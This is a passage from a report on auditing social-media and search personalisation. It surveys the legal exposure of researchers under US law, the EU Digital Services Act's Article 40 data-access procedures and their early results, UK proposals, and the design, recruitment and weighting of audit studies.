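Anyone who opens an account agrees to the platform's terms, so researchers who run test accounts and volunteers who install an extension may be in breach of contract. The company can close their accounts without going to court, change the terms during a study, or sue, usually for an order to stop and compensation for its losses.

Meta's terms might not bind people who never log in. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that they did not forbid Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public pages while logged out. Auditors can often collect search results without logging in, but they have to log in to study feeds.

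Platforms have responded by writing penalties into their terms of service. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or requests in a day beyond the permitted number. The audit by Morosini and colleagues logged about 243,000 decisions about posts over 24 days, so it would have stayed far below that limit, but it broke the ban on fake accounts.

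### Computer crime: what Sandvig decided

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If a website's terms define what is authorised, an auditor who uses a false name in breach of those terms commits a federal crime.

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of Hannák's co-authors on the Google study, went to court over this. They planned to post fake job-seeker profiles and job listings on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether the ranking of candidates depended on race or gender. They would label the profiles as fake and pay any fees. They argued that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech. A senior Justice Department official testified that he did not expect such a prosecution but would not call it impossible.

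In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March 2020 that the plan was not a crime under the CFAA. Judge John Bates reasoned that people rarely read terms of service, that the terms change often, and that treating a breach as a crime would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". Under the ruling, a person lacks authorisation only if they bypass a barrier that checks who they are, such as a password, so auditors who log in with the passwords for their own test accounts do not lack it.

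Auditors who cite the case as permission to break terms of service are claiming more than it gives them:

- Bates wrote that breaking the terms may still bring civil liability under other laws.
- He did not decide whether the Constitution protects such research. Once he had found that it was not a crime, he dismissed the case as moot. ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016), the case page of the civil-liberties group that brought it, lists the result as a victory, which is fair as far as criminal law goes.
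- He left open what happens after a company sends a letter withdrawing permission, and whether using a real firm's details to open an account is a crime.
- Courts elsewhere need not follow the decision, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) noted.

An earlier ruling in the same case, from March 2018, supports auditors even less. The court dismissed most of the claims and let the free-speech claim continue because the CFAA might apply to the plan. Morosini and colleagues relied on a 2018 US decision, apparently this one.

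### Van Buren, hiQ and the letter that changes things

In June 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate for money on a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the computer, whatever his reason for using it. The justices did not decide whether a contract can limit access or only a technical barrier can. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes the same uncertainty about terms of service and cease-and-desist letters, but predicts that courts will read the law narrowly. A year later the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites in breach of their terms is not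 enough for a federal charge.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* is the best-known case on scraping. hiQ, an analytics company, collected public LinkedIn profiles and went to court after LinkedIn sent it a letter telling it to stop. A federal appeals court found in 2019, and again in 2022 after *Van Buren*, that scraping public pages probably does not violate the CFAA, even after such a letter. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached its contract with LinkedIn by scraping and by using contractors with fake accounts. In December 2022, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop.

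Seeing a Facebook feed requires a password, so the nearest precedent for the volunteers' extensions is less encouraging. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court found that a company that had entered Facebook accounts with their owners' consent broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook explicitly told it to stop. Ad Observer's lawyers could have pointed out that Power Ventures sent its own requests to Facebook's computers, whereas the extension read advertisements that Facebook had already delivered to the volunteer. Sellars (2020), in *Facebook’s threat to the NYU Ad Observatory*, objected to calling this scraping at all for that reason. No court has ruled on the point in the NYU dispute, because Facebook never sued.

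### Copyright, database rights and trade secrets

The copyright in advertisements, photographs and videos belongs to whoever made them, and an audit usually has to copy them. US researchers rely on fair use, which favours analysis over republication, so publishing counts is legally safer than republishing the material. A platform generally cannot sue for copyright infringement over posts that its users own. X used contract claims to try to stop Bright Data from copying public posts, but a judge ruled in May 2024 that X was in effect trying to create a private copyright system.

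EU law also lets the maker of a database that took substantial investment forbid others to extract a substantial part of it, even if the individual items are not protected. Since 2019, EU law has allowed universities and non-profit research institutes to copy works and databases for scientific data analysis if they have lawful access, and contracts cannot remove this right. A campaigning organisation would have to show that research is its main goal to qualify, and a test account opened under a false name may not count as lawful access.

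Trade-secret law is a smaller obstacle to black-box audits. A ranking formula may be a trade secret, but US and EU law generally allow people to work out how a product behaves by observing it. The risk is greater for people who sign a confidentiality agreement to get data or who receive leaked code.

### People who appear on a volunteer's screen

A volunteer who agrees to share a feed also shares the photographs of friends who have not consented. This was the strongest part of Facebook's complaint against AlgorithmWatch. The group replied that its server deleted the friends' data on arrival, and its published code supports this. Under the GDPR, however, receiving and deleting personal data both count as processing, so the group still needed a legal basis for both. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by filtering inside the volunteer's browser, as data-donation tools do, so that the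 friends' posts never leave it. Ad Observer had less to filter because it collected only advertisements.

### Lawsuits and lost tools since 2021

X has gone further than Facebook by taking research groups to court. In July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of scraping posts and using another organisation's login to a monitoring service. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X had claimed millions of dollars in lost advertising, but advertisers had left because of what the group published, not how it collected posts. X appealed the dismissal.

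In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, a liberal media-monitoring group, over a report that the platform had placed large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X complained that the group had used an account that followed only extremists and big advertisers, and had refreshed the feed until the two appeared together. X's objection is fair if the report is used to estimate how often such placements occur, but the method can still show that they are possible. A Texas judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2024, after Media Matters had laid off staff.

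Platforms were also withdrawing tools they had offered voluntarily. In 2021 Edelson said Twitter's paid data service was the most comprehensive that any large platform offered researchers, but too expensive for many of them. In 2023, under Elon Musk, the company ended free academic access, and its larger packages reportedly started at $42,000 a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more data but is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms.

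Since Levine's letter, the US government has turned against outside scrutiny of online platforms. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which had helped to fund the NYU group, cancelled grants for research on misinformation. In May the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, and in August a judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the group's reporting. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They included the leaders of a German group that supports victims of online hate, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed lives legally in the United States, and a judge temporarily forbade the government to detain him.

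Edelson had asked Congress for a "safe harbor", a law protecting researchers who collect data directly and responsibly. Senators included one in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which they announced in draft in December 2021. They introduced the bill in December 2022 and again in June 2023, but neither version passed. A safe harbor would stop a platform from suing over a careful study, but it would not have forced Facebook to restore access to CrowdTangle.

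### Preparing for an objection

A research team should have a lawyer review the study design for each country before collecting any data, because a study can be legal under the CFAA and still break a contract or the GDPR. The review should also cover the volunteers, whose accounts are at risk. AlgorithmWatch built its add-on so that Facebook could not identify the volunteers who used it.

Collecting less data makes the other questions easier to answer. A study of advertising can collect only advertisements, replace names with codes in the browser and publish totals. If it needs advertisers' names, as the NYU team did, its protocol should say so and explain why those names are public. An outside review of the code before launch provides useful evidence later.

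Before it starts, the team should also write down what it wants to learn, why that is in the public interest, why the platform's own tools cannot answer the question, and which ethics committee approved the plan. Levine's letter and the proposed safe harbour both favour good-faith research, and a dated document is better proof of good faith than an explanation written after a complaint.

Finally, a project needs a plan for a cease-and-desist letter, which may turn a contract dispute into a possible CFAA claim. The plan should name the lawyer who will answer, the person who can pause collection the same day, and whoever will pay for a defence. It should also settle whether the project can keep donated data if the company demands its deletion, and the consent form should explain this to volunteers. Researchers should keep dated copies of any platform data they are entitled to store, and avoid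 running every project through the same people's accounts. When Facebook closed the NYU accounts, work that depended on its official data stopped, although the extension survived.

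## Article 40 of the Digital Services Act: asking platforms for their own data

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further than the safe harbor Edelson asked Congress for, which would have protected researchers who collect data themselves. It gives researchers a right to data held by online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess each year the risks they pose to European society, and Article 40 requires them to share data with researchers who study those risks.

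Researchers can ask for two kinds of data. Under Article 40(12), they apply to the platform for information already public on its pages, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), they apply to a national regulator, which can order the platform to share non-public data. A researcher whom the regulator approves is called a vetted researcher.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public | Non-public |
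| Who decides | The platform | The regulator where the platform has its EU base |
| Who can apply | Researchers with or without an institution | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| In operation since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Both require researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. A campaigning organisation can qualify for vetted access if it does scientific research in support of a public-interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

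### What non-public data could show

The *Commission Delegated Regulation* (European Commission, 2025) contains the detailed rules for vetted access. Its examples of data that researchers can request include individual users' exposure histories, data used to personalise recommendations, profiles used to target advertising, and the results of A/B tests.

Platforms' exposure histories could solve the recruitment problem because they include people who would never install a plugin or donate a file, and they cover phones as well as computers. Researchers could ask for a random sample of all Dutch users, without the losses that shrank Robin's panel.

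Ranking logs would show which posts a system considered but did not display. Suppose an app considers 1,500 posts for Ruth, of which 150 (10%) are political, and shows her 50, of which 15 (30%) are political. A plugin or a donated file would contain only the 50 posts, but the log would show that ranking tripled the political share. Comparing logs across users would show whether ranking triples the share for everyone, which would mean the system promotes political posts in general, or treats people differently, for example by tripling it for Ruth and halving it for her husband. This comparison would still leave out the earlier step in which the app picked the 1,500 candidates, partly from Ruth's history.

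Researchers could use the profiles that platforms infer about users to answer questions that several audits could not. Morosini and colleagues could not tell whether X had guessed a gender from their accounts' display names, and Amnesty International could not establish whether TikTok labels anyone as depressed. Company records could settle both questions if the companies store such guesses in a form that people can read. A ranking model may instead hold them as unlabelled numbers.

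Internal experiments would be the most precise evidence of what a system does with a signal. By the formula used for the Instacart study, a test with a million users in each group can reliably detect a difference of 0.004 standard deviations, a tenth of the smallest difference Meta's 2020 election experiment could detect. But companies mostly run A/B tests to learn about clicks and time spent, so the results may not cover users' opinions or health. Article 40 also covers only data the platform already holds, so researchers cannot use it to make a company run a new experiment or to recover ranking scores the company never saved.

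### From the portal to the data

Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator responsible for the DSA there. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, decides on vetted access. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, was in charge of 15 of the 25 services that the rules covered in September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

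An application goes through these steps:

1. The researchers register on the EU's data access portal and file one application for each platform. The application covers both their vetted status and the data they want. Every platform has to publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may ask for data that the catalogue omits.
2. They submit it either to the regulator in their own country or to the platform's regulator. If they choose their own, it writes an initial assessment and forwards the file. That assessment does not bind the platform's regulator.
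3. Within 80 working days, the platform's regulator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it has no access to the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets.
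5. If the two sides disagree, the platform can ask for mediation. The regulator does not have to take part or accept the outcome.
6. The platform provides the data in the way the request specifies. It may send a file, or it may let the researchers analyse the data inside a secure computing environment that they cannot copy it out of.

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), commercial interests alone do not entitle a platform to refuse a request, but they can justify changing how researchers get the data, for instance by adding security requirements. The platform also may not restrict which analysis software researchers use, and it must supply codebooks and records of changes to the data. A company that wants to refuse access entirely may have to challenge the request through Ireland's appeal procedures, under tight deadlines, according to *Article 40(4)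 of the Digital Services Act* by the Irish law firm Matheson.

### A refused request to TikTok

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to try this procedure, in a team of two computer scientists and one legal scholar from two Dutch universities. They wanted to study how people make money from political content. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, hidden influencer marketing and paid live streams on TikTok had apparently given some candidates an unfair advantage. The European Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks.

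As Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don't succeed*, recount, they asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably deliver, along with non-public data on reshares outside the app, posts that users had reported, and the company's internal rules for moderators. They filed the application with the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The refusal came from Ireland on 19 February 2026. They had failed five of the seven conditions:

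| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Failed |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed |
| Disclosure of funding | Apparently met |
| Data security and confidentiality | Failed |
| Data and period necessary and proportionate | Failed |
| Research on systemic risks or on measures against them | Apparently met |
| Free publication of results | Failed |

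The two "apparently met" entries are inferred from the researchers' published list of failures. If they are right, the regulator accepted that monetised political content is a risk worth studying, and most of its objections concerned proof and paperwork. The team's members worked full-time at universities, but they failed on affiliation because some of their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages in which the Irish regulator assesses documents.

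Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They wrote the application like a research grant application, but later concluded that it is a legal procedure whose outcome can be challenged in court. They also assumed that Dutch law would apply because they had applied in the Netherlands, but Irish law governed the decision.

They now advise researchers to treat an application as coming from the university and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A team from two universities may need a contract on who is liable for a data breach. Katrin Weller of GESIS, whose September 2026 keynote Bruns summarised, said that applicants also have to meet ISO 27001 and 27002, international standards for information security. Few social scientists could document compliance without help.

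They also advise researchers to wait until their application is ready before submitting it. They submitted their own before the Irish regulator published its guidance in February 2026. An incomplete application also delays other applicants, because one national authority handles applications for most of the large platforms.

The request for public posts may have been a further difficulty. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, expects researchers to consider first whether public-data access would meet their needs (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). The European Commission's rules allow a vetted request for data that is available elsewhere if the other source is unreliable or unsuitable, but applicants have to justify it. A test showing which posts the platform's interface failed to return would help an applicant in the same position do so.

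### Forty-nine applications and no approval

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most were about social media platforms and focused on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. According to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), Commission official Victor Alamercery said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving.

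Weller said on 16 September that regulators had still not approved any applications. By then the 80 working days had run out even for applications filed on 19 May, so the regulators must have refused some applications, extended the deadline for others, or sent them back. Weller said regulators and researchers go through several rounds of exchanges before a regulator considers approval. No approval was known by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the portal opened.

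The procedure may still work, since regulators, universities and platforms are all using it for the first time. But nobody yet knows whether a platform will deliver ranking data of the kind the rules describe, how complete it will be, or how long disputes over trade secrets will take. A doctoral student with three years of funding would take a large risk by building a thesis on this data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that funders often expect applicants to have the data already, while researchers without funding may lack the time and legal support to get it.

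### Public data: TikTok usually agrees, X often refuses

Public-data requests have produced more results because researchers have been able to make them since 2023. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German project, tracks the requests that applicants report to it. By July 2026 it had recorded 46, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14, according to *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a story from WIRED and Ars Technica. TikTok had approved 11 of 13. X had rejected 11 of 23 and made nearly four-fifths of all the rejections.

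The counts are small and come from people who chose to report. L. K. Seiling, who coordinates the project, thinks the real rejection rate is probably higher. Some researchers who were rejected may not have reported it, and others may never have applied because they expected a refusal. The difference between TikTok and X is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two platforms may have received different kinds of request. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Seiling and Sophia Graf said in a March talk that X rejected about three-quarters of applications. The lower share in July does not necessarily mean that X had become more willing to grant access, because the total of 23 includes undecided requests.

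The European Commission has better evidence on X because it could demand internal documents. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers public data. Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe the Commission's findings in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. For the first five months X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the requests part-time. They sometimes asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. They could take more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks.

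X had also rejected researchers because they had no institutional affiliation or lived outside the EU, and had steered rejected applicants towards paid access. The Commission found that none of this was lawful for public data. It also rejected X's argument that a study must be directly and exclusively about risks in the EU. A researcher may, for example, collect posts about elections around the world to understand how someone might interfere in a European one.

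Most importantly for projects like Ad Observer, the Commission held that a platform's terms may not forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data, and that researchers need not ask first. If the NYU team had been working in the EU under these rules, Facebook's objection based on its terms would have been much weaker. The ruling may help less with test accounts, because a ban on fake accounts is a separate term.

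Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released a partly redacted copy of the Commission's decision fining X in January 2026 and called it a secret censorship decision. The Commission published its own 181-page version in May (MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026)). The data access at issue was equivalent to a package that X sold to anyone for $5,000 a month.

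On 16 July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping. It has six months to make these changes and must then undergo an outside audit (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, and the Commission clarified several points before accepting it.

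### What approved researchers receive

A platform can approve most data requests and still not give researchers useful data. TikTok approves most of the requests on the tracker, but in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test of the data platforms supply. A research team ran test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and saved every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent them, along with the technical information attached to each. The team then requested the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces.

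| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Posts missing | 49.35%, from accounts with too few followers | 17.7–23.3%, within weeks |
| Data fields the browser received for a post | 236 | 186 |
| Data fields available to researchers | 100 | 32 |

The missing posts distort some results more than others. A study that used Meta's interface to measure how often Instagram recommends obscure accounts would find almost no such recommendations, because the interface leaves those accounts out. On TikTok, political posts disappeared at about twice the usual rate, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and some had already been viewed millions of times. The interfaces take up to four days to add new posts, so stories and live streams can disappear before they are collected.

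The percentages depend on what the test accounts happened to see, so they may differ for real users. The missing fields, which are a problem for anyone, include moderation labels and signals that TikTok or Instagram had demoted a post. This information is close to what a study of personalisation needs. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), the full study, notes that platforms decide for themselves which formats, accounts and historical records count as public.

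Even if Meta and TikTok approved every application, researchers could therefore still be unable to study much of what people saw. Bekavac and Palmieri want the audit of X to compare the data X supplies with what users see, as well as check that an application form exists. They also point out that X has promised that its contract will stop forbidding scraping, but has not promised to stop blocking scrapers by technical means.

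### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms objected to Article 40, arguing that their data is highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Weller observed that the same companies sell data to paying customers. This reply is convincing for public posts, since X could hardly call them too sensitive for universities while offering them to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

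That argument is much less convincing for vetted access. Nobody sells a list of every video that a named teenager watched last winter, and the people in a random sample of Dutch users would not have agreed to take part, whereas Robin's participants and TikTok's data donors chose to share their records. Platforms can also point to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic's app. This is why the safeguards are so heavy. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who were burdened by them, accept that as citizens they would be disappointed if such data came without strict protection.

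Sampling without consent can still be the less intrusive choice. A study that needs only the share of health videos in each person's feed could ask the platform to compute it and hand over one number per person, with no names or video titles. But researchers would then have to trust the company's classification of health videos. A secure environment is a better compromise, because researchers can examine individual records there without taking them away. If the platform runs it, the platform chooses the extract and hosts the analysis, somewhat as Meta did in its 2020 collaboration with academics. The regulator decides whether the platform or a third party runs the environment.

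Ranking data raises more specific concerns about trade secrets and security. Competitors and spammers would value the exact weights in a ranking formula, but a study of personalisation can often do without them. To learn whether an inferred interest in dieting leads a platform to show more weight-loss videos, researchers need the inference and the resulting scores for a sample of users, but not the model that connects them.

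Researchers worry more that platforms will define the data too narrowly. The DSA doesn't define "data", and platforms tend to interpret it as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets, according to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026). The Commission's own list includes individual exposure histories, which contradicts that reading. Weller called the platforms' data catalogues highly superficial so far. Applicants therefore have to guess what data exists, even though the regulator insists on precise, justified requests.

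### The services and questions Article 40 leaves out

Research under Article 40 has to concern systemic risks in the EU. The DSA's broad list of these risks covers illegal content, elections, public health, the protection of minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and consumer protection. A study of whether a very large online shop charges poorer customers more could therefore qualify, but a study of how people's taste in music changes probably could not.

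The size threshold is harder to get around. A national supermarket's app or a regional news site may personalise heavily but have far fewer than 45 million users. In that case, Article 40 gives researchers no right to its data, and they can use only the outside methods.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to the services covered, bringing the total to 28 (Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*). It listed ChatGPT as a search engine because ChatGPT can search the web and the DSA has no category for AI services. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so OpenAI has until about the end of December to comply.

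Access under Article 40 could be very useful for research on chatbot personalisation, because OpenAI could supply what ChatGPT had stored about a sample of users and which memories it retrieved for each reply. But if the designation covers only the search function, a request about a medical conversation in which ChatGPT did not search the web might not be covered.

Research that uses this data is also hard to replicate. Vetted researchers may not share the data with colleagues outside the approved team, or even with a journal's reviewers. They need a new application to reuse it for another project or to add a team member. Another team could in principle file an identical request, because the portal publishes a summary of each successful one, but it would probably have to wait months, and the platform might have deleted the records by then. Iamnitchi told WIRED that colleagues often cannot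 reproduce data from the public-data interfaces either, so they cannot check a researcher's work for errors. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that research on the most sensitive data may need new forms of peer review.

### Proposals in the United Kingdom

The DSA does not apply in the United Kingdom, which left the EU before the law existed. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues for similar rules because outsiders without data cannot tell whether measures to protect users work. For example, Meta agreed in August to default time limits and night-time restrictions for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement, and the British government expects similar protections for users in the UK.

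Boutopoulou was the lead author of a report by an independent taskforce that Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, had set up. The taskforce published it on 9 September 2026 and recommended three routes, as Gardener (2026), in *Final report*, summarises:

- Clearer legal guidance for researchers who scrape public data in the public interest.
- Common standards and more support for data donation.
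- A new body, established by law, that would accredit researchers, oversee how they handle data and arrange secure access.

The taskforce considers the new body its most significant proposal. Under Article 40, every university has to arrange its own lawyers, security documents and contracts for each application, and the regulator has to check the paperwork each time. A permanent intermediary could accredit a team once and reuse a secure environment it had already tested. It would also hold or control access to a lot of sensitive data, so its independence and security would need as much scrutiny as the researchers'.

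The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make rules on researchers' access to information from online services, but the proposed intermediary is only a recommendation. Until the UK has its own system, British researchers can apply under Article 40, which has no residence requirement, as long as they study risks in the EU.

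## Choosing and combining the designs

Regulators had approved no vetted request under Article 40 by early December 2026, so a team that starts a study now has to plan on using methods it can run itself. The table compares those methods with regulated access. Paired accounts are near-identical accounts that send the same request at the same moment, as in the Google audits. Test accounts have built up a history. Synchronised volunteers are real people who do the same task at the same time, as on Instacart.

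| Design | Question it answers | Control over causes | Realism | Mobile apps | Typical scale | Main legal exposure | Main ethical burden | Dependence on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired accounts | Does one signal change the results? | High | Low | Rarely | A few to dozens of accounts | Terms of service | Fake accounts, usually passive | Low |
| Synchronised volunteers | Do people see different things at the same moment? | Medium | Medium | Yes, by screenshot | Dozens to hundreds of people | Data protection | Personal details in screenshots | Low |
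| Test accounts | How does a feed respond to a history or trait? | High | Low to medium | Possible but hard | Dozens to hundreds of accounts | Terms of service | False signals to real users | Medium: it can ban accounts |
| Plugin panel | What do people see in a browser? | Low | High | No | Hundreds of people | Data protection | Tracking participants and their contacts | Medium: page changes break filters |
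| Data donation | What did people see on all their devices? | Low | High | Yes | Hundreds of people | Data protection | Sensitive personal histories | High: it writes the files |
| Feed experiment | Does a feed change opinions or behaviour? | High | Medium to high | Only with a built-in setting or the company's help | Thousands of people | Data protection; terms of service for extensions | Changing what people see | Low to high |
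| Regulated access | What did the company's systems show all users, and using what data? | Low, unless it includes A/B tests | High | Yes | Potentially millions of people | Data protection; liability for leaks | Records of people who never agreed | High |

The entry on phones for test accounts may improve, because Kaplan and colleagues developed a method that works on TikTok's phone app. Testing in the app instead of on the website could change results, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that TikTok's records included likes and follows made in the app but not those made on the website.

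### What a team gives up

Study designs that are better at isolating causes are usually less realistic. Hosseinmardi and colleagues explain that a panel of YouTube viewers can show what people watched, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. A test account can show that following recommendations leads to partisan videos, but a real viewer might have chosen equally partisan ones unaided. The researchers therefore combined the two approaches by giving bots real people's histories, and the plan below does the same.

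Recording people's browsing in more detail intrudes further on their privacy. The German institute GESIS blocks or limits recording on about 30,000 sites, in categories such as personal finance and private communication. Its plugin panel has the site's name for 96% of visits, but the full address for only 53% and the page itself for 50%. Researchers can therefore study which sites people use with little missing data, but they can see what people read there for only half of the visits.

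*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in donated chats. One tool keeps only the time and length of each message, which is enough to show whether both people contribute equally but not whether they are supportive or hostile. How much data a team should collect therefore depends on its research question.

Working without the platform also limits a study. Gauthier and colleagues ran their X experiment without the company, so they had a smaller sample and mostly self-reported compliance. Cooperation can work well when the organisation wants to fix a problem. *Access Denied* (2025) cites researchers who worked with a hospital and could find and correct racial discrimination in a model that assigned patients to health programmes. A platform defending itself in public has less reason to help. A team should be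 able to produce its main result without the platform, and use the company's data to extend or check it.

### One study of news, politics, commerce and health

The Amsterdam group used one plugin for all four subjects. This plan also starts with one panel but adds a different controlled test for each subject. It assumes a university team in an EU country, where participants have a legal right to their data.

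| Subject | Question | From the panel | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Do Google's links and AI summaries depend on the searcher's history? | Searches and results pages, from a plugin | Paired accounts repeat the panel's common searches at the same moment |
| Politics | Does declared age or gender change how much politics TikTok shows? | Donated viewing histories | Test accounts replay those histories with age or gender changed |
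| Commerce | Do prices or product rankings depend on browsing history? | Products and prices shown, from the plugin | Accounts with randomly assigned histories fill the same basket at the same minute |
| Health | How much misleading health content do people see, and does watching some bring more? | Donated histories, with expert labels on a sample | Copies of an account watch or skip health videos |

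For news, the panel's main contribution is the wording of the searches, because an auditor who invents queries may miss those where Google has the most choice over which results to show. In commerce, browsing histories are cheaper to build than purchase histories, but a null result from them would not show whether purchases affect personalisation.

The plan does not measure effects on opinion because the panel would be too small. The X experiment found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations when people turned the algorithm on. By the formula used for the Instacart study, detecting a shift that size reliably takes 2 × (2.8/0.12)² = 1,089 people in each group. Using participants' earlier answers would reduce that number, but the team would also need people who start on the chronological feed, who are a minority on X. A separate feed experiment suits this question better.

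### Recruiting 1,000 people

Gauthier and colleagues published their recruitment figures step by step:

| Step | People | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 13,265 | 100% |
| Completed the first survey | 6,043 | 46% |
| Completed the second survey | 4,965 | 37% |
| Ran the browser extension at the first survey | 784 | 6% |
| Ran it at the second survey | 599 | 5% |

Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 784 (13%) ran the extension. To get 1,000 extension users, a team would need about 7,700 people to complete the survey (1,000/0.13), and would have to contact about 16,900. If it needed 1,000 extension users at the second survey, the numbers would rise to about 10,100 and 22,100. Some of the people contacted were turned away because they seldom used X, so a study open to everyone could contact about 12,500 instead of 16,900.

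These figures may still be optimistic, because the X extension ran only once at each survey, for a payment of $2 or $2.50, and recording someone's browsing for months is a larger request. Only 383 of the 712 people who agreed to use Robin appeared in its news data, and losses at that rate would raise the 7,700 to about 14,300. GESIS pays €5 for installing its plugin and €5 for each month with at least 15 active days. At those rates, 1,000 people would cost up to €35,000 for six months, before any fee to a survey company.

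The Dutch LISS panel has about 7,000 members, so even the whole panel could not supply 1,000 extension users at the X experiment's rate. Robin's consent rate was much higher, nearly half, so a trusted panel may do better. Otherwise the team has to choose between a smaller random sample and a larger pool of volunteers.

The team would then ask the same people to donate their TikTok histories. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, made a similar request to 913 German Facebook users who already had tracking software installed. Of these, 725 said they were willing, and 345 (38% of those asked) donated at least one file that the researchers could link to their survey answers. At that rate, a panel of 1,000 would yield about 380 donors. The rate may be lower for TikTok, since Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which its users were less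 likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram.

AlgoSoc's *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that requests for longer histories raised dropout on Facebook and Instagram, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver the files. The plan is therefore to request three months of history, and to repeat the request three months later.

Even 380 donors may include few people with heavy exposure to a subject. *Data Donation*, a page from the American research organisation NORC, reports that 10% of users saw about half of all the gambling content in donated TikTok, Facebook and Instagram data. The same share of 380 donors would be 38 people, so the team should not expect to say much about the most exposed group. It should report how exposure is distributed as well as the average.

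### How consent can bias the result

*Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025), a statistics paper, gives the general condition for bias in a volunteer sample: the chance of taking part is associated with what the study measures. Suppose, in an invented example, that the population divides into four equal groups. People who worry about privacy see more health content, perhaps because more of them are ill, and are less likely to join:

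| Group | Share who join | Health content in their feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50, not worried about privacy | 24% | 6% |
| Under 50, worried | 8% | 10% |
| 50 or over, not worried | 12% | 14% |
| 50 or over, worried | 4% | 18% |

The true average is 12%, but the panel's average is 9.7% because the panel has too many young people and too few worried people. Weighting the two age groups to half each raises the estimate to 11%, which removes just over half of the error. Further weighting by age cannot remove the rest because worried people are still underrepresented within each age group.

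The team can get a better estimate by asking about privacy worries in the first survey, before it mentions the plugin. All 7,700 people will have answered, so the team can weight by worry too, and in this example the estimate becomes correct. Weighting reduces precision, because a few people from the groups that seldom join now count for many. Here, 1,000 participants give about as much precision as 670 from a perfectly random sample.

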